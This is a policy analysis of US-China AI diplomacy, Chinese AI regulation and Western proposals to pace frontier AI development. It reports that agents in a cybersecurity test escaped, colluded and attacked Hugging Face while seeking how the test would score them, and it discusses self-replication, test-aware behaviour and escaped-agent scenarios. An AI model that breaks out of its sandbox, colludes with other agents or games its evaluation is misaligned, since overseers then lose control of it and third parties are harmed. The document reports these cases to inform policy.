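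The scope of the military pledge is also unclear. Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Taken literally, the first version would rule out the automatic ship defences that navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react. The second, narrower version would allow almost anything, since a general could order an attack and leave the choice of targets to machines. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

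The United States and China had both shown little interest in detailed rules earlier in the year. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but neither of the two did.

The November talks produced a promise of unspecified guardrails and a military pledge that only one side has described in public. Officials may have done more in private. At the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, Trump and Xi will have another chance to explain what they meant.

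### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan classes the September agreement's dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which aim to make rivals more transparent to each other. Bessent described the purpose similarly, as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Lonergan argues that people should not judge the agreement as arms control. Neither measure would restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and neither includes any means of verification or enforcement.

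This seems right, and it lowers the standard the agreement has to meet, because a confidence-building measure can succeed while both countries race as hard as before. It also means the agreement barely changes the prisoner's dilemma, since a government still gains as much from racing as it did in August. The dialogue could still make restraint easier to agree on later if the two governments exchanged evidence that brought their estimates of the danger closer together. Sharing test results would probably help more with this than an incident hotline, if each side believed the other's results.

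### What a working channel would need

Governments have said very little about how the incident channel would operate. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

A channel for the US and Chinese governments to warn each other about AI incidents depends on both countries requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own government. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a US company and started breaking into a Chinese port's computers, the company would probably find out before the US government did. Unless the company had to report the escape within hours, the US government would have nothing to pass on, and China might learn of the attack from the port.

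Washington then has to decide whether the escape counts as an incident. A low threshold would produce many alerts and expose company secrets, tempting officials to ignore the rules, but a high one might delay the warning until the damage was obvious. The two sides could agree in advance on a few clear triggers, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or an agent that has reached systems in the other country and that its developer cannot stop.

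The person who answers in Beijing must understand the message and be able to reach both the port and the military at the weekend. Trade officials negotiated the channel, but they are not the obvious people to run it. The message should include enough detail for the port to defend itself, such as which networks the agent has entered and how to recognise it, but not enough for someone to repeat the attack.

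China also has to believe the warning. Chinese officers would know that US intelligence could use "our AI escaped" as an excuse for a deliberate attack, so a call alone might not reassure them. Washington could make its account more credible by giving details that China can check. For example, it could announce when it will shut the agent down, so that China can see whether the attack stops at that moment.

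Finally, a direct line between governments is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had been linked by a direct telephone line for years. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, emphasise regular contact for this kind of reason. Routine test calls and joint exercises would help, and would reveal gaps in the arrangements before an emergency did. OpenAI also called in September for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels to share warnings about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies and operators hold much of the information a useful alert would contain, so governments will need links with them as well as with each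 other.

### The case against the talks

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed the idea of a channel as soon as Trump returned from Beijing in May. He told Semafor that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

The worry about theft is stronger for some parts of the agreement than for others. A rival could learn little about building a better model from an alert about an escaped agent. It could learn more from an exchange on how to test advanced models, because a good test can show developers what to improve. Leaving out the testers' prompts, as Singer suggests, would reduce that risk. Distrust of China is a weak objection to a hotline, though it would be a very good objection to an agreement on pacing without verification, which nobody has proposed in the talks.

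Two other senators gave Semafor a more favourable view. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, said that the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship, although he wanted to see the details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks because he wanted some kind of international agreement on the limits. Former US officials have also argued that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This answers Blumenthal on his own terms, but China can learn the same things about the United States. The side that knows less about the other has more to gain, and that may be the United States, because American labs publicise much of what they do.

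Other critics think the summits achieved too little. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult for them "to take aggressive action together". The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in Washington. But in the same story, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable than a friendship between two leaders would.

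Past dialogues give some reason to doubt that. China suspended climate talks and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to the island. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned Trump to avoid disrupting relations over Taiwan. The same disputes could interrupt the AI dialogue, and because it began inside the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop it too. The two governments could protect the incident channel by agreeing now to keep it open even if they suspend everything else.

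These objections show that the talks are fragile and limited, but not that they make anyone less safe. They would do so if valuable technology leaked through them, or if governments used them as an excuse to delay rules at home. The second danger looks more serious at the moment, since Trump has welcomed minimum guardrails while rejecting strong regulation.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to bring more countries into an agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), his office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon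 start to improve itself without human direction.

The G20 is a promising place to try this. Its members include the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and it is small enough for real negotiation. G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, endorsed AI principles in 2019, but these were not binding. The group also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block or weaken the compact.

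Human oversight will be the easiest part to agree on, because Xi has endorsed it repeatedly and Bessent says that Trump accepts it for major military decisions. The United States and China have promised to disclose incidents to each other, and the disclosure part would extend that promise to other countries. An agreed definition of an incident would help both arrangements. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because outsiders would need access to unreleased models, which goes beyond anything Washington and Beijing have accepted so far.

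## Does the Chinese government want limits on dangerous AI?

The Chinese government already limits AI, but its rules mostly restrict what chatbots may write rather than how capable models may become. Its leaders often say that people must stay in control of AI, and in autumn 2026 senior officials described the dangers more bluntly than before. They also dismissed American calls to slow down. Officials can give speeches without acting on them, so laws, company practice and state spending are better evidence of what the government wants.

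### What officials say

In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (*Full text*, 2026). In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials often use about US technology controls. He also compared AI to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

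Articles that officials write for each other are probably more revealing than a speech to foreign guests. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, listed six AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen began with threats to China's political system and ideology, such as hostile groups using AI to spread rumours cheaply. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

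So Chinese officials who worry about losing control worry first about the party losing control of the public. That fear still gives them a reason to limit some of the same things as Western governments, such as AI agents that act without supervision. But Chen did not want less AI. He called it the main arena of global technological competition, with innovation as the driving force and security as "the baseline requirement" (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026).

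In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, went further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan as saying that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may not signal a change of policy.

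Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes the more usual official view in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). He says Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and manageable through regulation. He adds that recent jumps in capability and high-profile incidents have made AI risk a higher priority for the government. In terms of the race models, Beijing's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is probably rising from a low level.

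### What the law requires

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Regulators have approved hundreds of services this way. Under the national standard for these assessments, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of these refusal questions.

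The standard's 31 risks range from subversion and separatism to discrimination and stolen trade secrets. They concern what a model writes, so a model could pass the assessment while being very good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a lab can train a dangerous model and use it internally without it being assessed under this standard.

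Other rules mention bigger dangers but require little. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks and supporting AI research, but set no point at which a company has to stop. In September 2025, a standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and AI helping people build weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

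Even so, the registration system matters for any future agreement. Chinese regulators can already keep a model off the market, and they have staff and routines for testing models. They could add tests for biological or cyber risks without building a new system, but they would need new expertise and rules that also cover internal use.

### What laboratories and companies do

The most detailed Chinese work on extreme risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards before release, and if it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. These rules are close to what leading Western companies promise in their own safety policies, but no Chinese company has to follow them.

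The laboratory also tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas:

- No model crossed a red line in any area.
- No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without supervision.
- Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.
- Some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication.
- For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it.

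The hacking result is badly out of date, given what Mythos did nine months later. But the tests are still good evidence that a Chinese state institute takes these risks seriously enough to measure them. Scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai had already studied self-replication in 2024. They reported that an Alibaba model made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials, though they had given it the tools and told it to do so.

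Chinese companies have done less. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for safety and Alibaba a D-minus, though the US companies Meta and xAI also got Ds and no company did better than a C-plus. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in 2026, the model's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting a cyberattack, which suggests that safety practice at some Chinese labs is still weak.

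Some labs are also pursuing self-improving AI, the kind of progress that most worries safety researchers. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. That would help explain why they see little need for an emergency brake.

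Chinese scientists disagree about limits on dangerous AI, as Western scientists do. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has signed several joint statements with Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio. In one, from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories of another, from Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

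Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, takes the opposite view. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao thinks regulators should make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Yao and Gao both have standing with the government, so the joint statements show that officials are hearing a case for limits, but not that they favor it over Gao's view.

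### What the state pays for

The state spends heavily on catching up. In May 2024, it set up a third national chip industry fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In January 2025, state-backed investors added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. The government has announced no comparable fund for AI safety.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 follows the same priorities. In its recommendations for the plan, the party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as chips, and for the use of AI throughout the economy. It also asked for better AI laws and ethical rules, but in much less detail.

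Through AI Plus, its programme for spreading AI, the government wants more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Cowhig describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy that covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Much of the programme could go ahead with existing models, so a slowdown in frontier AI might hurt Beijing less than its rhetoric about development suggests, as long as China didn't fall behind other countries.

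Support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with limits, since nobody can recall a model after release. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference calls open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive AI development. Open models help Chinese companies gain users abroad and let Beijing present itself as the power that shares its technology. But the chair also asks governments to encourage open source "in a responsible manner" and to respect companies' own choices. That wording would let Beijing accept closed models later without reversing its position.

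### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for deliberately slowing AI development. He also urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the essay.

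Guo Jiakun, the spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In the part of his reply that Castillo and Chan report, Guo did not address whether AI development should slow, though many people took it as a rejection of slowing down. His objection fits the essay's passages on China at least as well as it fits a slowdown.

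The timing supports this narrower interpretation. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) notes that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not respond. It did respond to Amodei's essay, which combined a call for pacing with a plan to hold China back. However, the essay also got far more attention than the earlier statements, which might partly explain the response.

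State media explained the objection by describing a two-step plan in which the United States would first hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use its lead to write the world's safety rules. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War" script. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the newspaper's reporter Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

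This is propaganda, but the worry behind it is reasonable. If two countries agree to slow down while one keeps most of the advanced chips, the agreement protects that country's lead. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, told AFP that China fears "security" could be used to restrict its technological development. Lizzi Lee asked Castillo and Chan what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

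Private opinion is more varied. According to Zhuang, much of China's technology and policy community is sceptical of pacing but doesn't reject it. Some doubt Amodei's motives and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible. Both doubts are also common in the United States. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. The speakers are anonymous and readers can't tell how many conversations there were, so they show little more than that the view exists near the government.

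The official tone also softened quickly. Two weeks after the "fearmongering" remark, and just after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Leicht and Singer had predicted something like this in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Singer thought Beijing's reaction reflected geopolitics, not a permanent position, and might change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

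### What Beijing asks for, and why it prefers the UN

The Chinese government wants fewer restrictions on its technology and a say in the rules. It also cares about the terms on which it can buy chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) discusses a case from May, when the US government reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by late May.

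Fudan's analysts think that Beijing is willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. They call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. Fudan does not speak for the government, but its analysis suggests that a few shipments of chips would not persuade Beijing to show much restraint.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI rule-making. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces this to a governance plan that Xi launched in 2023, under which AI standards should rest on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a few countries. China has practical reasons to favour the UN. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them want cheap AI, which China can offer, more than they want limits on AI. China also has a veto in the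 Security Council. It can be shut out of smaller groups, as it was on the second day of the Bletchley summit.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan includes risk testing and sharing information about threats, as well as infrastructure, open source and training for poorer countries, but it would not cap any model's capabilities.

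The organisation was founded a year later. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding agreement sets up an independent body in Shanghai to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the members and calls the body a push to shape governance outside the UN system. That is in tension with China's insistence on the UN, although the founders promised to uphold the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

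Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. These are real benefits, but none of them limits frontier AI, and a body without the United States could not do that anyway. Limits that bind both leading powers would require negotiations between Beijing and Washington, which are also under way.

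### Is the concern genuine or a tactic?

Beijing may be genuinely concerned about AI risk but care more about catching up. Or it may talk about safety mainly to get export controls loosened and to look responsible while it catches up.

Some evidence supports the tactical reading. Diplomats led China's side of the 2024 Geneva talks, and their main complaint was US technology controls. The agencies that normally handle technical AI rules played only a supporting role. Geopolitechs suggests that China treated the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as it had once treated climate talks. In 2026, the AI dialogue began within trade negotiations, where each side can trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

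But Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima while the chip controls were still in place, and got no relief from them. The H200 episode also counts against the simplest version of the tactical reading, since a government that talked about safety only to get chips would have been keener to take them. The warnings from Chen and *Qiushi* appeared in Chinese journals for officials and party members, so they probably weren't meant as a way to bargain with Washington.

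The first reading fits this evidence better, though both can be true. A ministry can worry about escaped AI agents while trade officials in the same government use that worry as leverage in negotiations.

Beijing's refusal to slow down is very weak evidence about whether it wants limits on dangerous AI, though commentators often cite it as proof of bad faith. A cynical government would refuse, but so might a worried one that was behind. Roussel and colleagues calculated that a country well behind has to fear losing control of AI much more than the leading country does before it will join a mutual pause.

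Better tests would look at what Beijing does when the two readings predict different behaviour:

| Event | If the concern is genuine | If it is a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens chip controls | Beijing protests but keeps talking about safety | Beijing suspends the safety talks or demands chips first |
| Washington loosens chip controls | Interest in safety talks continues | Interest fades |
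| Regulators update China's AI rules | They require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, including in internal models | They keep to content and registration |
| The two sides hold another round of talks | Beijing sends technical regulators and lab scientists | Beijing sends mostly diplomats and trade officials |
| A Chinese lab finds a dangerous ability in its own model | The government delays the release and warns other countries | The release goes ahead, or officials hide the problem |

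The first test has already happened once, in November 2026. Washington had just tightened chip restrictions, but Xi still met Trump and asked for more communication on AI's safety risks. This is only mildly encouraging because the leaders had planned the meeting long before, and neither government has announced the separate round of AI talks due that month. If Beijing suspended those talks over Taiwan, that would be weak evidence of its views on AI.

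Observers should easily be able to see who is in the next Chinese delegation. At a Washington event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested that the two sides discuss how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Trade officials couldn't say much about either topic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution added that Chinese experts need a "green light from the top" before they can engage, so including them in the delegation would show that the leadership had approved their taking part.

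New domestic rules would be stronger evidence that the Chinese government wants limits, because they would slow down Chinese companies without getting China any chips. They would still fall well short of an agreement on pacing. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework for now, partly because the two countries see the risks differently.

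## Would Western governments limit their own AI companies?

European governments already limit AI companies by law. The US government, which has jurisdiction over nearly all the Western frontier companies, mostly asks them to limit themselves. This weakens any request Western countries make of China, because the US can't credibly ask China to accept a limit that the US itself refuses. For example, China has little reason to admit inspectors to its data centres if the US won't allow inspections of its own. The US also can't credibly promise to limit its companies unless it has the legal power to enforce the limit.

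### The White House

President Trump opposes slowing down AI, mainly because of China. He said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he has called the industry's warnings a hoax (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Days after agreeing to an AI dialogue with Xi, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

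His policies mostly match. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's order on AI oversight, and in June 2026 he signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. But that month his officials also restricted Anthropic's two strongest models because they feared that users could get around the cyber safeguards. Garekar notes that they had to use export control law because no AI safety law existed. So the US government can stop a company within days, but it has no published standard that companies or foreign governments could rely on.

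On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories are to set up four levels of checks, some run by outside evaluators and some by independent board-level overseers, and the text mentions possible future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Nobody can enforce the accord, but the Trump administration has now endorsed outside evaluators, which makes it slightly easier to ask China to accept them.

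### Congress and the problem of a treaty

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November's midterm elections (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and will take control in January. They plan to introduce bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026).

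Western governments could start from the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with support from both parties. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and they vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of these measures would cap what a model can do or how fast a company can improve it.

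Trump could also veto any bill. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the election, said Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster (a delaying tactic), and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

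Hashim expects a strong law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, because a defeated Trump might sign what he would once have refused. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the president's veto to favour light-touch rules. If nothing else goes badly wrong, Londono's forecast looks more likely than Hashim's. Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. One analyst told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

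A treaty would be harder still. The president has to negotiate it and send it to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. With 56 Democrats and all 100 senators voting, approval would again need 11 Republican votes, and a treaty that Trump disliked would never reach the Senate. The Senate can also reject a treaty the president supports, as it did in 1999 with the ban on nuclear test explosions that Bill Clinton had signed.

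Presidents can make some agreements alone, as Trump did with the incident channel. However, US law bars a president from promising militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or a new act of Congress. Nobody knows whether a limit on training AI models would count as such a limit. A later president can also abandon an agreement that the Senate never approved. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without Senate approval, and Trump has left it twice. Chinese negotiators would be sensible to ask for a firmer commitment, such as a US statute imposing the limit.

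### Brussels and London

The EU has restricted AI developers more than the US has, at less cost to itself. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market and, since August 2026, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. American and Chinese companies must also comply if they offer their models in the EU. But the Act exempts military uses and does not limit how quickly developers may advance their models.

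Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company Mistral, is well behind the frontier, so Europeans give up little by regulating it. The EU can show China that binding tests are workable, but Beijing would value a slowdown by American AI companies much more, and the EU can't offer that.

Britain calls for stricter limits on AI internationally than it imposes at home. The Labour party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. UK AISI tests unreleased models only when companies let it. The proposed Manchester Compact would be more persuasive if British law already required the independent checks it includes. Britain has some leverage because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although Google could respond to a strict law by moving the work to California.

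### What the companies proposed

In autumn 2026, some of the loudest calls for limits on AI companies came from the companies themselves. That July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. An August investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about how the test would score them.

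The attack did little damage, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that, since the summer, AI has done a growing share of the work of building the next AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Amodei concedes that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

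The essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
- Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
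- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Evaluators would be useful at every later stage. They can tell whether a laboratory is breaking a speed limit by reading its training logs, but not by testing only its released models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since started working with embedded evaluators.

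In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Many of the industry's employees also want the means to slow down. Nearly 1,400 people at frontier companies have signed a statement asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Leicht and Singer point out that the companies haven't agreed on whether "paced" refers to what models can do, how much compute goes into developing new ones, or something else.

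Sam Altman joined the call for pacing two days after Amodei's first essay, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

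They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a 10% chance every time, its perplexity is 10. At 20% it is 5, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. An agreement could set a perplexity that no model may go below until its developer has shown that the model is safe.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan thinks perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A cap based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could use it to make its model much better at hacking while hardly changing the model's perplexity. This is a serious flaw for a treaty, because rivals would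 have a strong incentive to look for such gaps. A cap on capability probably needs direct tests of dangerous skills as well.

### Objections from the White House and from critics of the industry

Many critics think the companies are asking for regulation out of self-interest. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that a company worried about its models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that companies also fear lawsuits over cyberattacks. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

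Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that the proposals would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf adds that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

The support of Altman, Demis Hassabis and other rivals suggests that the plan is more than a trick to help Anthropic. Their support doesn't answer Sacks, though, because they all run established companies that could gain if rules kept newcomers out. A better answer is to write rules that mainly affect the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do. A company that slowed down alone would face the prisoner's dilemma again, because it would lose ground while the danger from its competitors remained.

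Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to dismiss. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and earn far less than its engineers, may later apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems, which is good reason to doubt that advice alone is enough.

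Bank supervision offers a known remedy. The agency that supervises America's national banks charges them fees, but its examiners work for the government. Congress could fund AI evaluators the same way and give them the power to demand documents. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, so the two disagree more about whether to trust an industry version in the meantime than about the goal.

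Antitrust law is a more technical obstacle. Competitors who agree to slow their product development may be restricting competition illegally, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because it said bidding would lead to unsafe work. Leicht notes that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Shared testing standards are probably safer legally than an agreed limit on the speed of development. Congress could exempt both from antitrust law, or set the limit itself so that companies wouldn't need to agree on one.

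A law would also bind American companies that refuse to join voluntary pacing, though not companies in China. Leicht warns that if even one major developer stays out, the world still faces almost as much risk.

### What voters want

Large majorities of Americans support AI rules. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In October a Reuters poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

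Most Americans support AI safety rules even when told that the rules could slow development. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. But about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. British opinion looks similar. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

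In 2024, the University of Maryland showed more than 3,600 registered US voters arguments on both sides before asking for their views. Roughly three-quarters, including majorities of both parties, favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. This is encouraging for a treaty, but voters who support an agency in principle may not accept Chinese inspectors at an American company.

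Public opinion may also matter less than it seems from these figures, because few people vote on AI. Hashim thinks the issue decided almost nothing in the midterms outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters did act on data centres, passing more than 30 measures to restrict them, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned US expansion. Local anger over electricity bills could slow American AI more than Congress does, and the US would get nothing from China in return.

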